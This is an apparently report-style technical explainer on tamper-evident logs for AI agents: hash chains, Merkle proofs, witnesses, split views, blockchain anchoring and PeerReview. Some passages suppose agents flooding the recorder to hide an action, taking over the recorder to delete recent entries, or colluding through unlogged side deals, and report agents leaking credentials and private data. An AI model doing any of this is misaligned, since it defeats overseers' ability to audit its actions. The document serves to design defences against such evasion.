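The recorder hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until one hash, the root, remains. Changing any entry changes the root. In *Right to History*, Zhang (2026) built a log of agents' actions this way, using the layout of Certificate Transparency, the public logs of website certificates. Zhang's program puts a 0 byte before each entry and a 1 byte before each pair of hashes, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as an entry.

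An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose the supplier has the root and wants proof of entry 6, the planner's instruction. The company sends the entry and three hashes: h(5), h(7-8) and h(1-4). The supplier then does four calculations:

1. It hashes entry 6 to get h(6).
2. It joins h(5) and h(6) and hashes them to get h(5-6).
3. It joins this with h(7-8) and hashes them to get h(5-8).
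4. It joins h(1-4) with h(5-8) and hashes them to get the root.

If the result equals the root the supplier already had, the log contains the instruction in exactly that form. The supplier can check this without seeing the text of the other seven entries.

A consistency proof shows that a later log extends an earlier one without changing it. Suppose the supplier also kept the root from when the log had only six entries. The company sends three hashes: h(1-4), h(5-6) and h(7-8). The supplier hashes h(1-4) and h(5-6) together, which should give the older root. It then hashes h(5-6) and h(7-8) together to get h(5-8), and hashes h(1-4) and h(5-8) together, which should give the newer root. If both roots match, the first six entries are the same in both logs.

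If the company had removed the box size from entry 3 in the meantime, the newer root would depend on a different h(1-4). No single value of h(1-4) would then match both roots, so the company would have no valid proof to send.

The proofs stay short because each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. The July message board had about 70,000 messages, so its tree needs 17 levels above the entries, since 16 levels hold only 65,536. An inclusion proof for one message therefore needs at most 17 hashes of 32 bytes, or 544 bytes. With a hash chain, the proof needs a digest for each later message, which averages about 1.1 MB. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach compared a 3 KB proof from a tree with an 800 MB proof from a hash chain.

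In Zhang's tests, a separately written checker accepted all ten inclusion proofs it received and a proof that a 15-entry log extended a 10-entry log. When Zhang changed an entry directly in the database, that entry's proof failed against the original root.

These proofs are useful only to someone who already has a root. The recorder usually signs each root together with the number of entries, and this signed statement is called a checkpoint. An attacker with administrator access to the machine can rebuild Zhang's tree just as easily as a chain, and the new tree will be internally consistent. Crosby and Wallach insist on regular audits because an operator who knows that nobody will check a checkpoint can change the entries behind it. Parties outside the operator's control, called witnesses, have to keep the earlier checkpoints.

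An operator can use both a chain and a tree. Bindschaedler and colleagues chain every entry and also build a tree over each batch of 100. They hash the root of each batch's tree together with the result for the previous batch, so removing a whole batch breaks the link to the next one.

### What sealing costs

| System | Method | Hardware and workload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakrani | Hash chain | One 2.8 GHz Xeon-class core, Python; 10,000 events | 22.4 microseconds per event, against 0.24 for an unsealed list |
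| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Hash chain, and a tree for every 100 events | Apple M-series machine with 16 GB of memory, Python; 10,000 synthetic agent actions | Median 48.8 microseconds; 4.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile |
| Zhang | Tree, saved to disk after each action | Intel i7-14700K with a fast solid-state drive; 200 timed actions of each type | Median 0.7–1.3 milliseconds; about 400 actions per second |
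| Crosby and Wallach | Tree with signed roots | One processor core, in 2009; 80 million system log events | 1,750 events per second; 10,500 with signing moved elsewhere |

Nakrani's chain makes recording 93 times slower, but the added delay is tiny compared with a model's response time. Even if the July agents had written all 1.2 million of their posts in one day, they would have averaged 14 posts a second. Sealing those posts at 48.8 microseconds each would have used less than 0.1% of one processor core.

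Sealing also takes little space. Bindschaedler and colleagues' log entries grew from 272 to 512 bytes, but the chain and the tree added only 36 of those 240 bytes. The other 204 came from recording more fields in a different format. The workload was mostly artificial, but the overhead followed the same pattern when they replayed 38 events from real SWE-agent runs.

Zhang's program loads every hash in the tree each time it adds an entry or makes a proof, so it slows down as the log grows. A proof took 19 milliseconds with 10,000 entries, and Zhang abandoned a test with 100,000 because filling the log took too long. This slowdown comes from the program rather than the tree structure. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) describes a tree-based log for small connected devices that processed more than 130,000 entries a second and needed less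 than 5 MB of memory for 100,000 records.

Speed matters much more for a recorder in the kernel, because a busy machine can produce a huge number of file and process events. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues ran seven stress tests, including simulating a mail server and compiling the Linux kernel, on virtual machines with 36 logical cores of an AMD EPYC 9654 processor and 300 GB of memory. They measured how many log entries each recorder lost under the heaviest load, with 16 threads.

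| Recorder | Seal | Entries lost across the seven tests |
|---|---|---|
| eAudit | None | 0–4.9% |
| eAudit with Nitro's codes added | Forward-secure codes | 9.8–52.1% |
| QuickLog2 | Forward-secure codes | 30.9–98.0% |
| Nitro | Forward-secure codes | 0–2.2% |

The middle rows show that adding a seal to a recorder that wasn't designed for one can make it lose many entries. eAudit lost few entries on its own, but many after the researchers added the codes that Nitro uses. Nitro keeps a separate key and running code for each processor core, so that cores don't wait for one another, and it moves entries out of memory less often. It was 10 to 25 times faster than the existing sealed recorder in the stress tests and 2 to 10 times faster with ordinary programs such as a web browser.

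Lost entries are a serious problem for investigators even without an attacker, because the log still verifies without them. An agent could exploit this by flooding the recorder with file operations just before the one it wants to hide. An operator should load-test the recorder and have it log the time and the number of events lost whenever it drops any.

### The interval before an entry is safe

The seal doesn't protect a log entry until the recorder applies it. Many system recorders put events in a queue in memory and write them to disk a moment later. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues describe an attacker who gains root access and edits the queue before the recorder processes it, removing the evidence of how the attack began. Nitro eliminates this delay by computing each code inside the kernel as the event happens.

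For messages between agents, the delay until a copy or a checkpoint leaves the recorder's machine matters more. Until then, an attacker who controls the machine can delete the newest entries or, with a plain chain, rewrite everything since the last checkpoint that someone else holds. If the recorder sends out one checkpoint per batch, entries stay exposed for roughly the batch size multiplied by the average time between events. Bindschaedler and colleagues calculate that, at one event a second, this is 10 seconds for batches of ten and about 17 minutes for batches of 1,000. Agents tend to work in bursts, so the last few entries before a quiet period could wait for hours. The recorder should therefore close a batch after a fixed time, even if it isn't full.

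Schneier and Kelsey point out that a recorder with a fast, reliable and constant connection to a trusted machine can send each entry there as it writes it. Most companies that run agents have such a connection between their own machines and should use it, because sending entries this way protects the entries' text as well as the evidence of tampering. Erasable keys are then mainly useful for kernel recorders, which can't send every event immediately, and for periods when the connection fails.

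### Blocking an action until the log has it

If the recorder writes its entry before an action, the harness has to wait for the write, and the agents stop if the log fails. If it writes the entry afterwards, the agents can keep working during a failure, but some of their actions may never be logged.

An entry written after an action can show what happened, but not that anyone checked the action beforehand. The August revision of Sharif's format therefore has a required field for whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action. Decisions to block an action or refer it to a person must be recorded first. For systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, the format also requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message or writing to a database.

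For the filter order, the recorder would write "buyer is about to order 40 of F-210", wait for confirmation that the entry is on disk, and only then let the order go out. It would write the supplier's reply as another entry. If the machine crashed between the two entries, the log would contain an order with no reply, and the investigator would know to ask the supplier whether the order had arrived.

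Zhang measured the wait at about a millisecond, but Zhang's system doesn't use it to hold back commands. Agents run commands themselves and report the results afterwards. By default, the system also leaves the actions it rejects out of the log, although an investigator would want to see them.

An operator can reasonably hold messages between agents, and actions with outside effects such as orders, emails and deletions, until their log entries are on disk. The wait is short, and an investigator needs these entries most. Holding every file read in the kernel would slow the agents far more and bring less benefit, so the recorder can log file reads without making the agents wait.

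### Honest failures that look like tampering

A failed check shows that the stored data differ from what the recorder hashed. The cause may be a software fault rather than tampering, and if the log raises false alarms every week, people will soon stop investigating them.

The most common faults probably come from converting an entry into bytes. A program may write the same order as `{"part":"F-210","price":38}` or as `{"price":38.0,"part":"F-210"}`, and the two versions have completely different hashes. A database that reorders fields or changes the number format can therefore invalidate every hash in the log. Sharif's format requires a standard way of writing JSON, the text format in this example, with the fields in a fixed order. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a binary format, deterministic CBOR, because they found the rules for JSON more prone to error. With either format, the operator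 should also keep the exact bytes that the recorder hashed, so that a checker doesn't have to rebuild them.

Joining fields without a separator causes the opposite problem, because different entries can produce the same bytes. Entry number 1 with the text "40 filters" and entry number 14 with the text "0 filters" both become "140 filters". Writing the length of each field in front of it prevents this.

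Agents that work at the same time can also split the chain. If two recorders both read hash h₇ and each add an entry after it, the chain branches, just as it would if someone were keeping two versions of the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues send all entries through a single writer, which orders them by arrival and marks concurrent ones. Investigators should still use the parent hashes to determine the order of events.

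With a large team, a single writer can become a bottleneck, so each recorder may need its own chain. Schneier and Kelsey suggest linking these chains by having one recorder periodically send its latest hash to another, which enters it in its own log. If the planner's recorder has stored a hash from the buyer's recorder, anyone who rewrites the buyer's earlier entries must also rewrite the planner's log to hide the change. This protects well against an attacker on one machine, but not against an operator that controls all of them.

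A crash can leave half an entry at the end of the file. With erasable keys, if the recorder saves the new key but crashes before saving the entry, the log has a gap that looks like a deletion. If it saves the entry but not the new key, the old key survives and an attacker may find it. The recorder should save the entry, its code and the next key in one database transaction, which either completes or has no effect. After a restart, it should continue the same chain with an entry that records the restart and the last valid hash. If it began a new chain without recording the restart, an investigator couldn't tell a crash from a deletion.

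If the first key of a forward-secure log is lost, nobody can check any of the log's codes, and only the plain chain remains. The holder should keep a second copy in a separate place, even though each copy gives a thief another chance to steal the key. If the operator loses a signing key, old signatures remain valid, but the operator needs a new key for later entries, and outsiders need a way to confirm that it is genuine. The operator could announce a reserve key in advance and use it to sign a statement confirming the new key.

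The operator can test most of this on a copy of the log by changing an entry, swapping two, deleting one from the middle, cutting off the end, and rebuilding the whole chain. A checker with only the log should catch the changed, swapped and deleted entries, but it needs a recent checkpoint from elsewhere to catch a missing end or a rebuilt chain.

### Write-once storage and secure hardware

A seal can't prevent deletion, so Schneier and Kelsey recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, and mention writable CDs and paper printouts. Today an operator would more likely use a cloud service that prevents files from being changed or deleted until a set date. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain with write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits.

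Write-once storage and seals complement each other. The storage preserves the text, which can't be recovered from a hash. The seal lets a reader check a copy that has left the storage, and it reveals a missing file if the links around that file survive. Neither helps if a dishonest recorder never sends an entry. The operator should also find out who can remove the storage lock. Some services let an administrator remove it, so an attacker who steals the administrator's password can delete the log.

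Some researchers have built write-once recorders as separate devices. HardLog, for example, uses a small circuit board that receives the most important system events as they happen, so even an attacker with root access can't later change or delete them. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues say that such systems slow the machine down because it has to wait for the device, and that their special hardware makes them impractical for most cloud services.

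Secure hardware can also protect the recorder itself. Some processors have an enclave, a protected area whose memory even the operating system can't read. A recorder running in an enclave can keep its keys out of reach of someone with root access. SGX-Log and Custos both use Intel's version. Zhang proposes using an enclave to stop an attacker from rebuilding the tree, but hasn't implemented this defence yet.

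An enclave can also produce an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the program running inside. This could help show that the log is complete, which hashes alone can't do. If every tool call had to pass through a recorder in an enclave, an outsider could check that the recorder was the published version, not one the operator had modified to skip entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest this as future work. They warn that an attacker might steal the attestation key, and that agents might communicate without going through the recorder. An attested recorder therefore needs the same tests for unofficial channels as any other recorder.

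## Keeping the log's operator from rewriting it

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes a design for companies whose agents deal with one another. Each company keeps a hash-chained log and signs every entry with its own key. According to the paper, any later edit, or a deletion from the middle, breaks the chain. This exposes tampering by an outsider, but the company itself can rebuild the chain and sign it again.

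An operator with the log and the keys can rewrite entries, leave them out from the start, or show different versions of the log to different readers. Outsiders can detect rewriting and differing versions if they keep the operator's signed checkpoints. Checkpoints can't show that the operator never logged a message, so evidence of that has to come from elsewhere, such as the other party to the message.

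### What a chain held by its owner cannot prove

halo-record is a small Python package that writes an agent's tool calls, model calls and approvals to a hash-chained file. Its author, Brian Kuan, is open about the file's main weakness. On PyPI's *halo-record* page, he warns that an operator could remove an embarrassing day's entries and recompute the hashes, or fail to record something in the first place, without leaving any inconsistency.

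Kuan says a hash chain proves that nobody edited or reordered the entries, but an operator who recomputes the hashes can hide an edit as easily as a deletion.

Kuan's remedy is an outside witness that regularly stores the number of records and the latest hash. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* points out that a witness run by the vendor proves nothing to the vendor's customer. He plans to fund the project by selling a hosted witness service.

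The package's witness check can show only that no entry has disappeared since the witness stored the count, so "completeness verdict" is too strong a name for its result. If the recorder skips the researcher's reply about the box size, the count is one too low from the beginning, and the witness has no higher number to compare it with.

### How a witness checks a log

*The Agent Record* (2026), an Internet-Draft by an anonymous author, sets out a witness's work for a log with a Merkle tree:

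1. The witness fetches the latest checkpoint.
2. It checks the operator's signature.
3. It checks a consistency proof between the last checkpoint it saw and this one.
4. It countersigns the checkpoint.
5. It publishes the countersignature somewhere the operator can't write.

The witness needs only hashes and a count, so it never sees the messages. A plain hash chain like halo-record's gives the witness no short proof to check, so it can only store the hash until somebody with the full log recomputes the chain.

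Reviewers found serious mistakes in the draft's own software. Within a day, two of them, working separately, had each found a case where the software checked a signature with a key that came in the same file as the log. Anyone could pass that check with a forged log by creating a new pair of keys, signing the log and enclosing the public key. The supplier in the filter dispute would therefore need to get the company's public key from an independent source, preferably before the dispute began.

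A witness's first countersignature on a log is also weak evidence, because the witness had no earlier checkpoint to compare the log with. An operator could rewrite its log, give it a new name and get a first countersignature on the result. The draft tells readers not to treat such a log as witnessed. The draft's author runs a service on this design for more than 600 agents, with a checkpoint every five minutes, but as of August nobody else had built a verifier from the draft.

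### Checkpoints every ten minutes

Suppose the company sends a checkpoint to an outside auditor every ten minutes. The 09:10 checkpoint covers the first 1,200 entries, and the 09:20 checkpoint covers the first 1,260. The planner's instruction to the buyer, sent at 09:14:07, is entry 1,226. The company might tamper with the log in several ways.

| What the company does | What the auditor can detect |
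|---|---|
| Changes the instruction at 09:16 and recomputes the hashes | Nothing, because the 09:20 checkpoint covers the altered entry |
| Makes the same change at 09:25 | No valid proof connects the 09:20 checkpoint to the next one |
| Deletes the order from the log at 09:25 | The log no longer matches the 09:20 checkpoint |
| Adds an approval two days later and dates it 09:13 | The entry's position shows that it is newer than its date |
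| Never records the researcher's reply | Nothing |
| Records a false reply on time | Nothing |
| Erases the whole log | The loss, but the auditor can't restore the text |
| Stops sending checkpoints | The missing checkpoint, if the auditor is watching for it |

If entries arrive evenly, each waits an average of five minutes for the next checkpoint, and at most ten. This gap would probably not have helped the company, which had no reason to alter the log until 400 filters arrived. It is more useful to someone who immediately has something to hide, such as an agent that takes over the recorder and deletes the last few minutes of entries. More frequent checkpoints reduce that risk, but they don't help against a harness that drops certain messages before recording them.

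The auditor should record when each checkpoint arrives, because the time inside it comes from the company. The company should send a checkpoint even when the log hasn't grown, so that a missing checkpoint is always a warning sign. The company and the auditor should also agree on the log's name in advance. Otherwise, the company could keep two complete logs under different names, get both of them witnessed, and later produce whichever suits it.

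### Different versions for different readers

Suppose the company gives its insurer the real log and gives the supplier a version in which the instruction reads "Order 4 boxes of F-210". Both versions have valid hashes and signatures. Security researchers call this equivocation, or a split view. The insurer and the supplier could expose it by comparing checkpoints for the same number of entries, but they may never have a reason to talk to each other.

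A shared witness can keep the log from showing readers different versions, because an honest witness won't countersign a second version. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, readers can guard against these split views by requiring countersignatures from a quorum, a minimum number of witnesses. One countersignature isn't enough because it shows only that nobody has presented a conflicting version to that witness, as a participant on the mailing list of Sigsum, an open-source transparency log project, explained in 2022. Another message on the list describes the worst case, in which two readers rely on entirely different witnesses and the log can show each group of witnesses a different version without anyone noticing.

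Suppose all readers use the same list of *n* witnesses and require countersignatures from *k* of them. If two conflicting versions of the log both pass, at least 2*k* − *n* witnesses must have signed both, and those witnesses must be dishonest or compromised. If readers require two of three witnesses, one bad witness is enough for a split view. Requiring four of five means the operator needs three bad witnesses, but the log can't get a quorum if two witnesses are offline.

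The arithmetic is only useful if the witnesses are independent. An example policy from KTH, a Swedish university, lists three witnesses and appears to require signatures from two. Judging by the domain names, one of the three belongs to the organisation that runs the log. That organisation could countersign both versions itself, then get the second signature for each version from a different honest witness. Readers should leave the log operator's own witness out of the count.

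Many devices under one organisation's control also count as a single witness. According to transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network*, Google's TrustFabric team is responsible for the whole ArmoredWitness network, and the ecosystem needs more independent operators.

An operator can also mislead a reader with a genuine but old checkpoint. Sigsum's *checkpoint timestamp continued* (2021) describes a log that keeps sending the same old checkpoint to a monitor (a program that watches for unexpected entries) while sending newer ones to others. The monitor misses the new entries, and nobody can prove misconduct afterwards because every checkpoint is valid. One remedy is to include a timestamp in each checkpoint and have the witnesses verify that it is roughly correct, so that a reader can reject a checkpoint that is too old.

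### Timestamps, witness networks, SCITT and blockchains

The simplest outside evidence is a trusted timestamp under RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001. The company sends a checkpoint's hash to a timestamping authority, which returns a signed statement of the hash and the time. This proves the checkpoint existed by that time, but not that it was the only one. The authority doesn't check whether one checkpoint extends another, so the company could obtain timestamps for two versions of the log and later show only one.

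Public transparency logs became common with website certificates, which tell a browser which key belongs to a site. Certificate issuers submit their certificates to public logs, where a site's owner can look for any that it never requested. Major browsers reject most certificates that lack proof of logging, so issuers have a strong reason to log them. Agents' messages are usually too private to publish, but an operator can publish checkpoints. The supplier could also copy the browsers' rule by refusing any order without proof that it is in the company's log.

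Public witnesses for such checkpoints are still at an early stage. As of April 2026, Google ran development and staging witnesses on a best-effort basis and was preparing a production witness. In 2024, developers on the Sigsum mailing list discussed countersigning delays of about one to ten seconds. That is short enough for checkpoints, but the delay would be noticeable if an agent had to wait after every message.

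SCITT offers a more formal service. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the general design, and the IETF published it as a standards-track document in June. A transparency service checks the signature on a statement, applies its published rules, adds the statement to an append-only structure and returns a receipt. Anyone with the service's public key can verify the receipt offline. The statement can contain a hash instead of a message's text, and an operator can register the same statement with several services.

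The SCITT architecture requires a service to show everyone the same sequence of entries but lets the service decide how to ensure this. A receipt is therefore only as trustworthy as the service or its auditors. Emirdag's expired proposal for agents requires the service to be independent of the operator, and its guarantees are void if one organisation plays both roles. Records must reach the service within 300 seconds of capture. Even with these requirements, an operator and a service that collude can invent or suppress records.

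Emirdag also expects gaps in the sequence numbers to reveal suppressed records, even if an attacker controls the software that captures records. This works if the suppressed record already had a number. If the software drops an action before numbering it, the next action gets that number, leaving no gap.

In the *Checkpointed Local Log* draft (IETF archive, 2026), the operator keeps the log and sends only checkpoints, rather than every record, to a witness, which can be a SCITT service.

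With blockchain anchoring, the operator writes its checkpoints to a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. The table compares the four options.

| Option | Whom the reader must trust | Can it expose two versions? | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFC 3161 timestamp | The timestamping authority | No | Low | Usually seconds |
| Witness network | Enough of the witnesses | Yes, if the readers' quorums overlap | Low | About 1–10 seconds in Sigsum's discussion |
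| SCITT service | The service and its auditors | Yes, if the service is honest or somebody audits it | Depends on the service | The receipt may come at once or later |
| Blockchain | The blockchain, and the source of the log's address on it | Yes, if both versions use the same address | From a fraction of a cent to several dollars per checkpoint | Seconds to minutes, depending on the blockchain |

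### What "Agent Flight Recorder" measured

Bindschaedler and colleagues built blockchain anchoring into their "Agent Flight Recorder". Each log entry has eight parts: the action the model proposed, the policy checks, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the sources the agent had used, the software versions, and who had delegated the task. They deliberately left out the model's reasoning.

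After each batch of entries, the recorder sends a 32-byte root and a link to the previous root to a small program on the blockchain. The program stores them with the sender's address and the time. If the operator sends two roots for the same batch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

The team sent 100 roots to a test network and used the amount of computation required to estimate costs on live networks. For 100,000 entries in batches of 100, it estimated $6,885 on Ethereum's main network and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. The 3,000-fold difference comes entirely from the fees the team assumed, and actual fees change constantly. At the assumed fees, a checkpoint every ten minutes would cost about $991 a day on the main network and 33 cents on the cheaper one.

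In a test, the recorder also detected all ten split views, but only with anchoring switched on. This result follows almost directly from the design, because the test compared each false batch with a root the team had already anchored.

In a test using a simulated attack, a text search for policy checks returned 79 entries, only one of them relevant, while a search by field returned only that entry. The same team wrote the incidents and the queries, so other investigators may see a smaller improvement.

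Bindschaedler and colleagues argue that only blockchain anchoring lets parties who never agreed on a neutral witness settle a dispute. They based this on a comparison of designs and didn't build the alternatives. Even with anchoring, the parties need a reliable source for the address the operator uses, and an operator can delay anchoring while it edits the log. The blockchain also doesn't store the messages.

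The paper acknowledges that a timestamping authority or transparency log may be cheaper and simpler than blockchain anchoring when companies already do business together. It would probably be enough for the filter company to send each checkpoint to its main suppliers and its auditor, and also to a public witness once one offers a reliable service. Blockchain anchoring makes more sense for agents that deal with strangers.

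### Receipts between organisations

Suppose the supplier also uses an agent, which takes orders and keeps its own log. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each organisation sign the records of its own agents' actions. The signature proves that the organisation has committed to the record, but not that the action happened.

A receipt signed by the other party is better evidence. In *Notarized Agents* (2026), the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it, so the agent can't falsify the record of its requests alone. Receipts can also reveal that the operator left a message out of the log. If the company signs a receipt for the supplier's message "F-210 comes in boxes of ten" but leaves it out of its log, the supplier can use the receipt to prove the omission.

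Alshammari and Bahsi (2026), in *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging*, built a checker that accepts a claim of receipt only if the receiver has signed it. A log entry or a successful transmission isn't enough. The checker rejected all 17 sets of evidence with deliberate faults. However, the same party administered both the log's keys and the witness's keys, so the test doesn't show how the system would work with an independent witness.

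### PeerReview, step by step

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) combines commitments, receipts and audits in one system. The system suits any network of computers whose programs always give the same outputs for the same inputs, and is especially useful where the computers belong to organisations that may not trust one another. The paper reports tests on a network file system, an email service and video streaming.

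1. Each party keeps its own hash-chained log of every message it sends or receives.
2. To send a message, the company records it as, say, entry 57. It attaches the previous hash, h₅₆, and its signature on the number 57 and the new hash, h₅₇.
3. The supplier calculates h₅₇ from h₅₆ and the message, then checks the signature. If the check fails, the supplier discards the message. If it succeeds, the company has committed itself to this message and everything before it in the log.
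4. The supplier records the message with the company's signature, and returns its own signed number and hash as a receipt. It can't invent a message from the company, because it would need the company's signature.
5. If the receipt doesn't come, the company asks the supplier's witnesses to deliver the message. They treat the supplier as suspect until it acknowledges the message.
6. Both parties forward the signatures they receive to the signer's witnesses. The witnesses demand the entries in between and check that all the signed hashes belong to one chain, which exposes a party that keeps two versions.
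7. The witnesses rerun a reference copy of the party's program on the messages in its log and compare the results with what the party sent. A difference proves that the party broke the rules.

PeerReview's witnesses read the log as well as storing checkpoints, so a company that appoints a witness has to let it see the messages.

If a party's misconduct affects an honest party, even through a chain of messages, every honest party will eventually have proof against at least one of the dishonest parties involved, or permanently suspect one. That dishonest party may be an accomplice who passed a message on, rather than the party that started the misconduct. No one can produce valid proof against an honest party, and any suspicion of an honest party eventually ends.

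These guarantees rest on six assumptions.

| Assumption | Does it hold for AI agents from different organisations? |
|---|---|
| The same inputs always produce the same outputs | Usually not |
| A message eventually arrives if the sender repeats it often enough | Yes, in normal conditions |
| The hash function is sound | Yes |
| Each party has a key tied to a fixed identity | Yes for companies, but harder for short-lived agents |
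| Auditors have a copy of the program and can restart it from a saved state | Rarely, because companies keep models and instructions private |
| The party or at least one of its witnesses is honest | Depends on who chooses the witnesses |

In tests on 2007 hardware, signing added about 1.5 milliseconds to a request and its reply. With five witnesses per party, network traffic rose from 18 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Two witnesses per file server cut each server's capacity to about a third, because the servers spent the rest of their time checking one another.

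In a large group, guaranteeing every party at least one honest witness takes many witnesses. If up to 10% of 1,200 parties are dishonest, each party needs 120. With witnesses chosen at random, a formula from Haeberlen and colleagues gives six per party if the group accepts a 1% chance that some party has only dishonest witnesses. If 700 of the 1,200 parties are dishonest, the share of agents that joined the July attack, each party needs 22. Having organisations audit one another is safer than leaving the auditing to their agents.

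### Replacing the replay check

The commitments and receipts carry over to AI agents without much change, since they depend only on messages and keys. The replay check doesn't carry over as easily, because an agent's output can differ on replay even if nobody cheated. As an illustration rather than a measurement, Kuan wrote in *Show HN*, his launch post for halo-record, that giving an agent the same prompt 50 times produces 50 slightly different actions or answers.

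Part of the variation in a model's output comes from the random numbers it uses to choose words. A 2009 follow-up to PeerReview by Backes, Druschel, Haeberlen and Unruh describes a way for auditors to check a program's random numbers. The method doesn't remove the small numerical differences that arise when a server processes several requests together.

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) gets exact replays only by fixing the model, software and random seeds and running one request at a time on an otherwise idle server. For models that an outside provider hosts, it repeats the run several times and reports how often the outcome changes. These repeated runs may help find a cause, but they can't prove that a company altered a particular reply.

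An auditor can still replay the harness. PeerReview records unpredictable events, such as the time, as inputs, and an auditor could treat the model's replies the same way. Replay would expose a harness that changes the supplier's reply from "40 boxes" to "40 filters" before the buyer's model receives it. The company's log must contain the supplier's original reply, because the supplier signed it. Replaying a correct copy of the harness on that reply produces "40 boxes", which doesn't match the model input in the company's record. The auditor has to check the model's replies separately, for example against the model provider's copies.

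Haeberlen and colleagues also suggest replacing replay with direct checks against a specification, or inspecting the record in court. For agents, the specification could include rules such as "every order needs a matching instruction", which a program can check without predicting what the model would write.

### Messages missing from both logs

Suppose the supplier's agent privately offers the buyer better terms on a later purchase if it orders 400 filters instead of 40. Neither agent asks for a receipt, and neither log records the offer. The order then goes through with valid signatures on both sides. An investigator who has only the logs would find no sign of the offer. Du and Chen assume that agents influence one another only through the recorded channel, and acknowledge that an auditor who has only the record can't see anything outside it.

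Haeberlen and colleagues considered such hidden faults of little practical importance, because the dishonest parties appear to everyone else to follow the rules. That is reasonable for file servers, whose correct behaviour is easy to define. But an agent's order for 400 filters can follow the rules and still result from a secret deal, so the hidden message may be the whole explanation for the order.

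If only the agents collude, an honest company can still record the offer with a proxy in front of its model. If the companies collude too, they can remove the offer from every record they control before the next checkpoint, and the witnesses will countersign what remains. Investigators would then need evidence from someone else, such as the model provider's copies or a bank's record of a payment.

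## Protecting personal data and secrets in the log

Investigators want the full text of every message, with copies on several machines. But each copy is another place where someone can steal personal data, passwords or business secrets, and privacy law may require the operator to delete some of this data.

Suppose the researcher's reply about the filters also included a former sales representative's mobile number, found in an old quotation. The representative has never dealt with the company, but its log now has her number in the quotation, the reply and the planner's input. If the planner makes ten more model calls with the reply still in its input, a proxy that logs full requests saves ten more copies. The same log holds the supplier's price, the company's spending limit and the agents' reasoning about both, all of which would interest a competitor.

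### Personal data in agents' messages

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often agents share personal data that their task doesn't require. Its 1,000 scenarios cover healthcare, finance, law and business, and each has a set of private facts and a list of the ones the task needs. Two agents, a coordinator and a worker, handled each scenario with five different models. At least one unneeded fact appeared in the agents' messages in 68.8% of 4,979 runs, but in the final output in only 27.2%. In one healthcare workflow, a scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, then produced an appointment confirmation with no unneeded private facts.

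In 41.7% of the runs, data leaked into the messages or the agents' shared memory but not into the final output. A log of final outputs alone would miss these leaks. Logging the messages and shared memory as well would let an operator find them, but it would also create another copy of the leaked data.

The exact rates probably don't apply to other systems. The models are old, and their rates ranged from 28.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96.2% for Mistral Large. A separate test without simulated attacks gave rates of only 28–35%. The paper attributes the difference to the attacks, but in its main test, 69.3% of runs leaked even without attacks. In a third, smaller set of scenarios, final outputs leaked more often (48%) than internal channels (31%). Agents clearly share too much, but each operator has to measure how much its own agents leak.

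Logs that include reasoning can expose even more. In 100 sampled scenarios, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sent private data to outside tools in 74% and left it in the logs in 85%. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute the gap to the model's reasoning, which included data that the model then withheld from the tools.

### Passwords and keys

Passwords and keys take up less of a log than personal data, but a thief can use them immediately. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) searched the raw logs of 45 coding-agent sessions and found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 of 102,233 records, spread over 16 sessions. Some were probably false matches. The most certain matches were 208 copies of five keys.

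*Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) reports a much lower rate for a security-testing agent, with credentials in 1,059 of 230,935 sessions (0.46%). That count covers only what users pasted into their prompts, whereas Khan and K S searched whole records, which may explain part of the difference. One GitHub access key appeared 1,023 times in three sessions by one user.

Agents also give keys to one another. In the July 2026 incident, METR found that an agent had posted working Hugging Face credentials to the message board. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) examined Moltbook, a site where AI agents post to each other, and found that 101 agents had posted 572 strings in the format of keys for online services.

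A key that never expires is still dangerous in an old log. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which connect agents to tools, and reports that 53% relied on fixed keys or tokens. The safest approach is to keep keys away from the model, as *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues. The agent requests an action, and software with access to a vault adds the key as the request goes out. A proxy in front of the model then has no key to record. An operator that finds a key in a log should replace the key as well as delete the entry, because somebody may already have read it.

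### The duty to erase

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for a stated purpose and to delete it when they no longer need it. Article 17 gives people the right to have their data erased, with exceptions for data that an organisation needs for legal claims or must keep by law. The company could therefore keep the messages about the order during its dispute with the supplier, but it would struggle to show that it also needs the former representative's mobile number.

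If the recorder hashed the number as part of the reply, deleting the number makes verification fail at that entry, just as tampering would. The company then has to either accept a log that fails verification or keep personal data it has no right to keep.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, addresses the same conflict for blockchains in its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (final version, 7 July 2026). Part of the guidelines doesn't apply to chains that a single organisation controls, but the EDPB notes that the protective measures could be useful for those too.

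Under the EDPB's guidelines, an organisation can't excuse non-compliance by saying that its technology makes deletion impossible, and it can't assume that it may keep data for as long as the chain exists. If it didn't plan for deletion, it may have to delete the whole chain. The EDPB therefore advises keeping personal data outside the chain and putting only a proof of existence in it. For a message log, this means storing the text separately and sealing a value computed from it.

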